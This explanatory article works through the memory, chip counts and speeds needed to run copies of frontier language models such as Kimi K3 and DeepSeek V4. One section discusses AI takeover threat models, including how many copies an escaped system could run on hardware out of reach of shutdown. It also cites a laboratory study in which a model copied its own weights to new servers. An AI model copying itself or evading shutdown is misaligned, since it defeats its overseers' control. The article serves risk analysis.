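# The Hardware Needed to Run Copies of a Frontier AI Model

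## What does running a copy of an AI model involve?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities are stored in a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training on trillions of words of text. After training, the weights are an ordinary file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model, which engineers call inference. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more hardware to train than to run. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) gives 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training such a model and "only a few" for running it. A developer who has just finished training can therefore run many copies of the model on the same machines, and people with far fewer machines can run it too.

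These chips are accelerators, processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI requires, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. One accelerator draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven.

### One request from start to finish

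Suppose a user hands a model a contract of 6,000 words and asks for a summary of 750.

Before a request arrives, the operator copies the model's weights from disk into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an accelerator. The space they take up depends on how many there are and on their precision, the number of bits used to store each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters whose weights anyone can download. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they fill 500. That is still too much for any one chip in Epoch AI's example, so the weights are spread across a rack of 72 linked accelerators. Halving the number of bits also roughly doubles the speed of the arithmetic, but common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little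 room for further reductions.

The software splits the contract into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the contract is 8,000 tokens long and the summary will be 1,000.

In the first stage, called prefill, the chips read the contract by processing all 8,000 tokens in parallel. For each token, they compute intermediate results that they will need for processing every later token, and store them in the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values"). Without the cache, the chips would have to process the whole contract again for each new word of the summary. Kimi's cache for this contract takes up about 280 megabytes.

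The model writes its output one token at a time, in a stage called decode. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research centre imec, illustrates the process with a line of Poe. After "Once upon a midnight", the model gives a high probability to "dreary". The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model cannot start on the thousandth token of the summary until the 999th exists, no matter how many chips are available.

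Different parts of the hardware limit prefill and decode. Processing a token takes two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight the token passes through. Each operation is a FLOP, and engineers rate chips by how many they perform per second, in FLOP/s. An Nvidia B200 performs about 2.25 quadrillion per second at 16-bit precision. That rate limits prefill, because the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens. In decode, it uses the weight for only one token of the summary and has to read it again for the next, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves out of HBM. The B200 moves about 8 terabytes per second, but when it serves a single user, its arithmetic units still spend much of decode waiting for data.

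By Epoch AI's figures, the 72-chip rack could in theory read the contract in about one millisecond and write the summary in about 870 milliseconds, if every step moves all 500 gigabytes. Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi's predecessor and estimated that they used about 30% of the stated bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. At those rates, writing the summary would take around eight seconds, at about 125 tokens per second. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one such line of work produces.

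### Total and active parameters

Most large models now use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the model into many sub-networks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so it uses only some of the model's weights.

Take a small invented model. It has a common part of 10 billion parameters that every token uses, and eight experts of 10 billion each. For every token a router, a small component that scores the experts, picks two. The model then has 90 billion parameters in total but only 30 billion active parameters, the share that takes part in producing any one token. Its arithmetic is that of a 30-billion-parameter model. Its memory has to hold all 90 billion, because the next token may go to any of the other experts. (Real models make this choice afresh in each of many layers, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

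The gap between total and active parameters is much wider in current models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters for the larger model, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active. The smaller model has 284 billion total and 13 billion active. At two operations per active parameter, the larger model's weights require roughly 100 billion FLOP per token, while a model of equal size without experts would need 3.2 trillion. Estimating the larger model's memory needs from its active parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too low.

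The bandwidth needed falls between what the active weights and the full set of weights would require, depending on how many users the system serves at once. One user's token needs only the active weights, but different users' tokens go to different experts, so a single step on a busy system can use nearly all the experts. Epoch AI assumes a busy system in its calculation for Kimi.

### Instances and running copies

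The word "copy" is used for two things. An instance is a complete set of weights loaded on a group of chips, ready to run. A running copy is one separate line of work that an instance carries on, such as a conversation with a user or a long task that the model pursues step by step as an agent. An instance can serve many running copies in the same step, and the number it serves is the batch size. As imec explains, they all share the weights, but each has its own KV cache. Running copies on one instance therefore have identical abilities, though each works only from its own text.

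A case with 50 conversations shows what happens to an estimate that confuses the two. Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, works out the theoretical speed of a 70-billion-parameter model without experts on two Nvidia H100s, the flagship chip of 2022. At 8-bit precision the weights take 69 gigabytes. Each conversation adds a cache of about a quarter of a gigabyte. Finn assumes 64 users; with 50, the same arithmetic gives 12 milliseconds per step, so that each conversation receives about 82 tokens per second and the instance produces about 4,100 in all. (Finn notes that most measured results reach 20 to 50% of such ceilings, which does not affect the point.)

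One instance of this model occupies two chips and runs 50 copies at once. Confusing copies with instances would lead someone to set aside 100 chips for 50 copies, when two are enough. The figure of 4,100 tokens per second is the combined output of an instance's 50 copies, so each copy writes about 60 words per second, not 3,000. A cluster of 10,000 chips holds 5,000 instances, which together run 250,000 copies and produce about 20 million tokens per second. Multiplying 4,100 by the number of copies instead of the number of instances would give about a billion tokens per second, which is fifty times too high.

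Prominent estimates switch between the two meanings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it". He then wrote that each of these "million copies" could work independently on unrelated tasks, which fits the description of running copies. For Finn's small model, a million instances would need two million H100s, while a million running copies would need 40,000.

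### Training is one job, inference is many

During training, thousands of chips work on a single computation. Each processes its share of the text, and the chips must frequently combine their corrections to the weights before any of them can continue, so the links between them must be very fast and one slow machine can delay the rest. Researchers are looking for ways to reduce the need for such fast links, but frontier training still takes place mainly in large, tightly connected clusters. Inference divides naturally into smaller jobs. The chips inside one instance need fast links because they hold different pieces of the same weights, but separate instances don't need to be linked to each other. An operator can run one in Texas and another in Norway, and if the first fails, the second keeps running. A cluster that trained one model can therefore run thousands of independent instances, though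 these could also be spread across a thousand buildings.

### Why the number of copies matters

This last property is why hardware for inference comes up in debates about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems with aims their developers did not intend could take control from people. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, makes the classic argument from numbers. Karnofsky granted that the systems might be no smarter than people and asked how many there could be. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI, he concluded that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Amodei's "millions" is lower by a factor of about a hundred, which suggests how much such figures depend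 on their assumptions. Karnofsky's figure depends on estimates of both training and running requirements for a system that nobody had yet built.

One objection is that people can switch the servers off. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but answered that "a relatively modest amount of property" out of reach of a shutdown could house a huge population of them. Whether that is right depends on how much hardware each copy needs. The objection would be strong if each copy needed its own rack, but much weaker if a thousand capable copies fit in one.

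Barnett considers the same quantity from the perspective of governments. To enforce rules that restrict training, governments need to monitor only large clusters. Once a dangerous model exists, the rules would have to cover every small cluster able to run it, and Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model could run on clusters nobody monitors.

A model's weights are easy to store. Barnett estimates that those of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions at least one laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and the model, given the opportunity, copied them to new servers. But before a copy can run, someone or something must load the weights into enough fast memory. If a capable system escaped its developer's control, the chips it could access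 would limit how many copies could run at once, how fast each could work, and where they could run. A pair of accelerators can run in an office, while a rack of 72 draws about 72 kilowatts for the chips alone and needs a room with enough power and cooling.

AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, written when nobody knew how to turn hardware into general AI, argues that the danger of doing so depends on how much computing hardware the world has and how efficiently it converts into AI. Analysts now commonly measure the amount of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power, usually judged by arithmetic speed alone. The unit is convenient but leaves out memory. Epoch AI has since built an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold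 in a year in which its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The efficiency of the conversion had no figure when AI Impacts raised it. For language models it comes down to three quantities that engineers can measure: the memory to hold the model, the speed of one copy, and the number of copies sharing the chips. Memory decides how many chips an instance occupies, and with that the smallest installation that can run the model at all. Speed decides how long a piece of work takes from beginning to end, which extra instances do nothing to shorten unless the work divides into parts. The number of copies per instance converts a stock of chips into a workforce:

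running copies = (chips available ÷ chips per instance) × copies per instance

total tokens per second = running copies × serial speed

Each additional copy on an instance tends to slow the others, so a count of copies means little without the speed at which they run. Nvidia describes a benchmark called AgentPerf that counts how many agent tasks a system can run simultaneously while keeping every one above a set speed. It reports the result per accelerator and per megawatt.

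## How much memory does a frontier model need, and how many chips is that?

An instance needs enough fast memory for one set of weights and for the KV caches of all the copies it runs. The size of the weights follows from a short formula:

bytes of weights = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, would take up 5,600 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, 2,800 at 8 bits and 1,400 at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is the relevant one because Moonshot AI included rounding to 4 bits in the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with 4-bit weights, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek did the same for the experts in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Developers used to train models at 16 bits, and people who wanted a smaller version rounded the weights afterwards, which reduced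 quality somewhat.

The formula uses total parameters rather than active ones because each token may need different experts. Moonshot AI lists 104 billion active parameters for K3, which would fill 52 GB at 4 bits and fit on a single H100. But in nearly all of K3's 93 layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. If it picked at random, a single copy would use about 84% of a layer's experts within 100 tokens and 99% within 250, which is less than a page of text. Real choices are less even, because a text on one subject tends to favor some experts, but an operator cannot know in advance which ones a copy will never need. Keeping some experts in slower memory is possible but slows the model considerably, so operators normally load all of them into HBM.

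### How large are frontier models?

The companies with the strongest models do not publish parameter counts, and Epoch AI notes that little is known about how their architectures differ from those of open models. Estimates therefore use open models as proxies. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 1 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and the later K2.6 is about the same size. Mistral released a 1-trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). DeepSeek's larger V4 model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The largest Kimi model nearly tripled in size in a year with the release of K3.

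The one published comparison of K3 with closed models is in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *AgentX* puts K3 in the same range of parameter counts as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 and uses it as a stand-in for them, but gives no parameter counts for the Claude models and no source. SemiAnalysis follows the industry closely and worked with Anthropic staff on the data for its benchmark, so it may have good information, but Anthropic has not confirmed the comparison. The Claude models could also easily have twice or half as many parameters as K3 and still be in "the same range", which would double or halve the number of chips needed.

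Test results are a weak check on this. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scores close to Fable 5 on many coding tasks but trails it overall. That is consistent with the two models being similar in size, but developers keep getting more ability out of a given number of parameters. Moonshot AI puts K3's gain in scaling efficiency over K2 at about 2.5-fold. A closed model could match K3 with fewer parameters, or be much larger and have cost more to train.

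### From gigabytes to chips

The four Nvidia chips in the table below differ widely in memory. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM. An H200 has 141, since Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing center, gives 1,128 GB for a server with eight of them. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* lists 192 GB for the B200 generation and 288 GB for the B300 generation, in the versions that Nvidia builds into 72-chip racks under the names GB200 and GB300. (Epoch AI's total for a GB200 rack works out at 186 GB per chip, so the usable amount may be slightly lower.)

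The smallest number of chips that can hold the model is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one chip, rounded up. The table gives this number for the nominal size at 4 bits and for the files that the developers released. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, a summary of the V4 release, lists V4 Pro's files at 865 GB, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's at 1,561 GB.

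| Chip | HBM | V4 Pro, nominal 800 GB | V4 Pro, file of 865 GB | K3, nominal 1,400 GB | K3, file of 1,561 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

K3 does not fit on one B200 server. The server's eight chips hold 1,536 GB in total, and K3's actual file is 25 GB larger than that, so it needs a ninth chip. At its nominal size of 1,400 GB, it would have fit with 136 GB to spare.

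Part of the extra size comes from the 4-bit format. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the format divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores an 8-bit scaling factor with each group. That adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, or about 88 GB for the whole model. The rest comes from parts that Moonshot AI left at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists these as the attention layers, the shared experts that every token uses, the component that reads images, and a few others. If roughly 50 billion parameters, under 2% of the total, stay at 16 bits, they would account for the remaining 73 GB. The average comes to about 4.5 bits per parameter, which is also what the cloud company Runpod found. With only one of these two additions, the model would still have fit on the server.

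Even a 1,500 GB file would have left too little room there, because the chips also need working memory for intermediate results and a cache for each running copy. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives K3 configurations that let vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, use 88 to 92% of each chip's memory for everything it does. At 90%, eight B200s offer less than 1,400 GB.

Nine B200 chips would hold the weights, but operators don't build instances of nine. The software usually gives each chip an equal share of every layer, and K3's 96 attention heads (the units that look back at earlier text) divide evenly among 8 or 16 chips but not among nine. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) therefore gives 16 as the minimum for B200s. One server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB, and vLLM writes that the model "can barely fit" on it. The cloud company Spheron calculates that 743 GB remain after loading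 the weights. The 10% reserve leaves about 510 GB of that for caches.

### The memory each copy needs

A running copy's cache grows with its text:

bytes of cache = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens

Kimi K2.6 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives 61 layers for a model in the same family. At one byte per number, each token takes about 35 kilobytes, so a text of 8,000 tokens takes the 0.28 GB mentioned earlier, and one of 128,000 takes 4.5 GB.

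These numbers are small because K2.6 compresses its cache. In a conventional design, each layer stores several keys and values for each token. The model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to get information from them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a common version with eight keys and eight values, each made up of 128 16-bit numbers. That makes 2,048 numbers, or 4,096 bytes, per token in each layer. With 61 layers, a text of 128,000 tokens would need 32 GB.

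K2.6 instead uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token and layer, it stores a summary of 512 numbers, from which it can derive the keys and values for all heads, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. This reduces the count by a factor of 3.6, and storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size, so the cache is about a seventh the size of the conventional one. Epoch AI estimates that MLA roughly quadruples the operations that attention needs per token, but the arithmetic units are often idle at this stage.

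DeepSeek V4 also shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge the entries of every 4 tokens into one, and others merge every 128, while the most recent tokens stay uncompressed. At a million tokens, the length of several novels, V4 Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's and about 2% the size of the conventional design's. A conventional cache with V4 Pro's 61 layers would take 250 GB, so V4 Pro needs about 5 GB.

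In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers keep an MLA cache that grows with the text. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the other 69 keep a record of fixed size, which the model overwrites with each new token. The layer's dimensions imply that each record holds 96 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, which take 3.1 megabytes at 16 bits, or 0.22 GB for all 69 layers. The 24 MLA caches together add only 14 kilobytes per token at 8 bits.

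| Cache for one running copy | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional design, 61 layers | 2.0 GB | 32 GB | 250 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 GB | 4.5 GB | beyond its limit |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33 GB | 2.0 GB | 14 GB |

On short texts, K3 needs slightly more memory per copy than K2.6, because its fixed record takes up its full space from the first token. On long texts, K3 needs less than half as much memory per copy, even though it has nearly three times as many parameters, so total parameters are a poor guide to cache size. Developers are still shrinking the cache. vLLM describes a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose cache can store its summaries in 8 or even 4 bits.

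### When caches fill the memory

Caches take up as much memory as the weights when the number of copies equals the size of the weights divided by the cache per copy. For K2.6, with nominal weights of 500 GB, that happens at about 1,800 copies with 8,000 tokens each, or 111 copies with 128,000 tokens each. With a conventional cache, it would happen at 16 copies with 128,000 tokens each.

Whether an installation gets that far depends on how much memory it has beyond the weights. Discoverer puts K2.6's real requirement at about 640 GB. On a server with eight H200s, that leaves 488 GB, enough for about 108 copies with 128,000 tokens each, and the weights are still more than half of the total. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13,400 GB. A single instance spread over the whole rack could hold the caches of more than 2,800 such copies, and the weights would then take up only about 5% of the memory.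 (Fewer may be practical, since every additional copy also costs speed.)

AI agents bring installations closer to this limit because they work with long texts. SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replayed them on various chips. In the runs with V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that the median request had 88,000 input tokens and one in twenty had more than 404,000. The caches on eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens, which was nearly enough for 384 sessions at once, at about 112,000 tokens each. Eight B200s had room for 22 million.

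A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, but a B300 server has roughly twice as much room for caches because the weights take up the same 865 GB on both servers. After loading them, the B200 server has 671 GB left and the B300 server has 1,439 GB. Once an installation can hold the model, all further memory goes to running copies, so a modest increase in memory per chip can double the number of copies that fit.

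The same measurement suggests that real systems need far more cache than the formula gives. The B300 server's additional 768 GB made room for 21 million more tokens, or about 37 GB per million, while DeepSeek's comparison implies about 5 GB per million. Part of the gap probably comes from the serving software, which reserves memory in fixed blocks and keeps extra checkpoints to reuse text it has already processed. How the operator divides the model among the chips also matters. MLA's summary serves all attention heads, so when each chip handles some of the heads, every chip may need its own copy of the entire cache. On eight chips, that would leave an eighth of the expected room. This layout gives each user the fastest responses, but vLLM warns that it limits the effective cache size. Newer software can avoid the duplication by dividing the cache by sections of the text.

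When the caches no longer fit, the software moves some to slower memory, or deletes them and processes the text again later. An instance with too little memory still works, but its copies spend more time waiting.

### Chips for one usable instance

Engineers have run these models on between 4 and 32 chips. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes running a 4-bit version of the model on four B200s, which have 768 GB of memory in total. SemiAnalysis ran V4 Pro on servers with eight B200s or eight B300s. Runpod ran K3 on eight B300s with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and vLLM recommends 16 H200s for K3, in two servers. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, although 20 would have held the weights.

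Operators who serve many users choose larger installations. NVIDIA suggests 16 GB300 chips for K3, or 24 if separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked accelerators for efficiency, because each chip stores and reads fewer experts when they are spread over more chips. Umans, a company that runs K3 for customers, writes that the smallest useful production set-ups are bigger than one B300 server.

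The minimum number of chips grows almost in proportion to the number of bits per weight. At 8 bits, K3's weights alone would need 10 B300s, which in practice means two servers. At 16 bits, they would need 20, or three servers. Assuming 16 bits because older models used it would overestimate the hardware for K3 by a factor of three or more.

The memory needed for context grows with the number of copies. One K3 copy with a million tokens of context adds a 14 GB cache, less than 1% of the size of the weights, and still fits on eight B300s. A hundred such copies add 1,400 GB, which brings the weights and caches to almost 3,000 GB. That requires at least 11 B300s, and therefore a second server. A closed model with twice K3's parameters would need about 11 B300s for its weights alone at the same precision.

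## How fast can a single copy work?

Eight H200s hold DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 260 GB of memory to spare. A copy running on that server writes one token at a time, so its speed depends on how quickly the chips complete each step, or pass through the model. In each step, the chips do arithmetic, read weights from memory and exchange results with each other. When the server runs only one copy, arithmetic takes the least time of the three.

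### Arithmetic per token

The weights take two operations per active parameter, and attention to earlier text adds more:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + attention FLOP

For V4 Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, the first term is 98 billion FLOP. The attention term grows with the length of the text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives it for a conventional design:

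attention FLOP = 4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens of earlier text

Llama 3 70B, a model without experts that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, and the heads in each layer together handle 8,192 numbers, so attention needs 2.6 million FLOP for every token of earlier text. At about 53,000 tokens of earlier text, attention needs as much arithmetic as all 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 avoids much of this work because some of its layers attend to only a small, selected part of the compressed cache. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs only 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, even though it has more active parameters.

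Eight H200s perform about 16 quadrillion FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At that rate, the 98 billion FLOP needed for one token would take 6 microseconds, and one copy could write 160,000 tokens per second. Real systems are far slower because the chips have to read the weights first.

### The bandwidth ceiling

V4 Pro's active parameters take up 24.5 GB at 4 bits each, and a copy running alone on the server must read all of them once per step. Eight H200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Reading 24.5 GB therefore takes 0.64 milliseconds, about a hundred times as long as the arithmetic, so the server can complete at most 1,570 steps per second.

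The real ceiling is somewhat lower. DeepSeek stores only the routed experts at 4 bits, and the other active weights take up more space. If all 49 billion were at 8 bits, the ceiling would be about 780 steps per second, so the true figure is probably in between. The chips also have to read the copy's cache. V4 Pro's cache for a million tokens is only about 5 GB, but a conventional one of 250 GB would lower the ceiling to 140 steps per second.

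Developers can raise the ceiling by using fewer active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a newer model that activates 8 or 16 billion parameters per token. Before the final stages of training, it performs about as well as V4 Pro. With 16 billion active parameters stored at 4 bits each, a step reads 8 GB, so the ceiling on the same server rises to 4,800 steps per second.

A copy would gain much less than that in practice. Epoch AI's fit for Kimi's predecessor, with 30% of the stated bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, gives about 140 tokens per second for V4 Pro on eight H200s. For the newer model it gives about 175. Reading a third as much data makes the copy only 25% faster, because the fixed delay accounts for most of each step. (The delay varies between systems, so these are rough figures.)

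Much of the delay comes from the way GPUs run software. Each step runs thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel has to start up, wait for data from other chips and write its half-finished results back to HBM. On a busy server these delays are small compared with the useful work, but with a single copy they take up most of the time. SemiAnalysis adds that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, while memory latency, the wait before the first data arrive, has not improved.

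### Why adding chips stops helping

Spreading a model over more chips divides the reading among them, which should make each step shorter. But the chips then have to combine their partial results before they can continue. Erdil, a researcher then at Epoch AI, built a model of this trade-off that includes arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network latency:

time per token = delays from kernels and the network + the longer of reading time and arithmetic time

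Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so only the longer one counts toward the total time. Erdil assumes that communication cannot overlap with either, and so adds all of its time.

A conventional AI model needs four exchanges between chips in each layer, or 320 per token for Llama 3 70B. The table applies a simplified version of the mathematical model to Llama 3 70B at 16 bits. In this version, a message takes one microsecond to pass from one chip to the next, and the number of chips in each exchange grows with the square root of the total.

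| H100s | Reading the weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4 ms | 0.3 ms | 46 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 153 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Going from 2 chips to 8 more than triples the copy's speed. It runs fastest on 26 chips. It is slower on 100 because the time spent on exchanges grows by more than the reading time shrinks.

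Faster memory also raises the top speed less than proportionally. In the simplified version, doubling the bandwidth raises it by about 26%, and so does halving the number of bits per weight. Erdil supports this with data on an earlier generation of Groq chips, which had 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The fastest service using them was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips.

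The full model includes two more delays: about 7 microseconds to set up each exchange and 4 to start each kernel. They add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token over 320 exchanges. With standard software, Llama 3 70B therefore could not exceed about 290 tokens per second on any number of H100s if each step produced one token.

Larger models are slower. For models without experts, Erdil finds that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. If a model with 8 billion parameters runs at 400 tokens per second, one with 70 billion should run at about 135 and one with 405 billion at about 56. Those predictions were close to what leading services on Nvidia chips achieved in 2024.

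### Several tokens per step

A technique called speculative decoding gets around the limit of writing one token per step. It works because a model can check several tokens in parallel, as it does in prefill.

Suppose a large model is summarizing a contract and has written "The tenant must pay". A small, fast model, the drafter, guesses that the next four tokens are "rent", "on", "the" and "first". The large model processes all four guesses in a single step and computes its own probability for each. If that probability is at least as high as the drafter's, the software accepts the token. If it is lower, the chance of acceptance is the large model's probability divided by the drafter's. A token that the drafter rated at 80% and the large model at 40% has a 50% chance of being accepted.

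At the first rejection, the software discards the rejected token and every guess after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the drafter did. If it rejects "first" and draws "fifth", the step has still produced four tokens. The drafter then continues from "The tenant must pay rent on the fifth". Under the rule for accepting and replacing tokens, every possible text is exactly as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so the gain in speed doesn't reduce quality.

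The average number of tokens per step depends on the chance *a* that the software accepts a guess and on the number of guesses *g*:

tokens per step = (1 − *a*^*g*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

If each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted and the drafter makes four guesses per step, a step produces 2.95 tokens on average. If the large model takes 10 milliseconds per step and each guess takes 1 millisecond, the whole step takes 14 milliseconds, or 4.7 per token, which is about twice as fast as without a drafter. Making more guesses per step adds little, since at 80% the average can never exceed five tokens.

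The extra checking adds almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Finn calculates that an H100 working at 8-bit precision must use each weight it reads for about 295 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less, because each guessed token needs its own experts. If K3's router picked experts at random, checking four tokens would mean reading almost four times as many expert weights as checking one. The copy would still save some time, because the fixed delays in each step are the same however many tokens the step produces.

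Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, Erdil's model predicts that Llama 3 70B goes from 69 to 95 tokens per second at about the same cost, and that Llama 3 405B goes from 35 to 71. (Erdil's text gives the 70B model's gain as 66%, but these figures work out to 38%.) Some developers now build the drafter into the model itself. DeepSeek V4, for example, includes modules trained to predict tokens further ahead.

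The next table shows Erdil's results for H100s with speculative decoding, which fairly represent what was possible in early 2025. The economical setting balances speed and price to resemble what commercial services offered.

| Model | Top speed, one copy | Economical speed | Cost per million tokens at economical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 tokens/s on 24 chips | 107 tokens/s on 7 chips | $0.27 |
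| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 tokens/s on 48 chips | 61 tokens/s on 8 chips | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 tokens/s on 14 chips | 116 tokens/s on 54 chips | $1.10 |

The last gains in speed are very expensive. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour, a single copy of DeepSeek-V3 running at 215 tokens per second on 14 chips costs about $36 per million tokens. When 247 copies share 54 chips, each runs at 116 tokens per second and the cost falls to $1.10 per million tokens. The single copy is less than twice as fast, but each token costs about 33 times as much.

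### The fastest systems of 2026

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis published results for TileRT, a program that removes most of the delays between kernels. TileRT turns the whole decode stage into one large program that starts once and stays on the chips. It also assigns different tasks to different chips. In the attention layers of one model, one GPU selects the relevant parts of the earlier text while the other seven do the remaining work.

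SemiAnalysis tested TileRT with GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 8-bit precision on eight B200s. A copy wrote 494 tokens per second with inputs and outputs of 1,000 tokens each, and 340 with inputs of 8,000 tokens. The best results with conventional software were 256 and 181, even with the advantage of 4-bit weights. The bandwidth ceiling for GLM-5 at 8 bits on this server is about 1,520 steps per second, so TileRT's faster result is about a third of that ceiling.

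To reach these speeds, the eight chips serve only one copy, and other servers handle prefill. TileRT also needs a lot of engineering for each model. At the time of the tests, the public version supported only GLM-5, its successor GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Nobody has published a comparable GPU result for a model as large as K3.

Other companies avoid HBM and keep the weights in SRAM, a much faster type of memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so an ordinary chip holds little of it. Cerebras makes chips the size of an entire silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of SRAM. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that a wafer has 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300, or about 43,000 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading K3's 52 GB of active weights would take just over a microsecond, and nearly all the time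 needed to produce a token would be spent running the layers in order.

Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, calculates that K3 would need 59 wafers. Each of its 93 layers takes about 16 GB at 4 bits. The 69 layers with a fixed-size record fit two to a wafer, and the 24 layers with a growing cache get a wafer each. A token takes about 2 microseconds to move from one wafer to the next, or 0.12 milliseconds in all. Chieng writes that Cerebras runs multi-trillion-parameter models this way at 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second, but gives no measurement for K3.

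This speed requires a large installation. Cerebras's newest system, the CS-4, has three wafers per rack and draws about 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), a Chinese news report. K3 would fill 20 such racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts, while the eight B300s that can hold the model draw roughly 10 kilowatts. The wafers could serve many copies at once, because each wafer can work on a different copy's token. From the cache sizes given earlier, they would have room for about 185 copies with 256,000 tokens of text each. Running all of them at once would take about 14 kilowatts per copy, not far from what TileRT needs. The main difference is that running even one copy at this speed requires all 59 wafers.

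The fastest published figure for a frontier model comes from the same company. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the model's size or the number of wafers. Er says this is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5, which implies that Fable 5 generated about 68 tokens per second in normal customer use.

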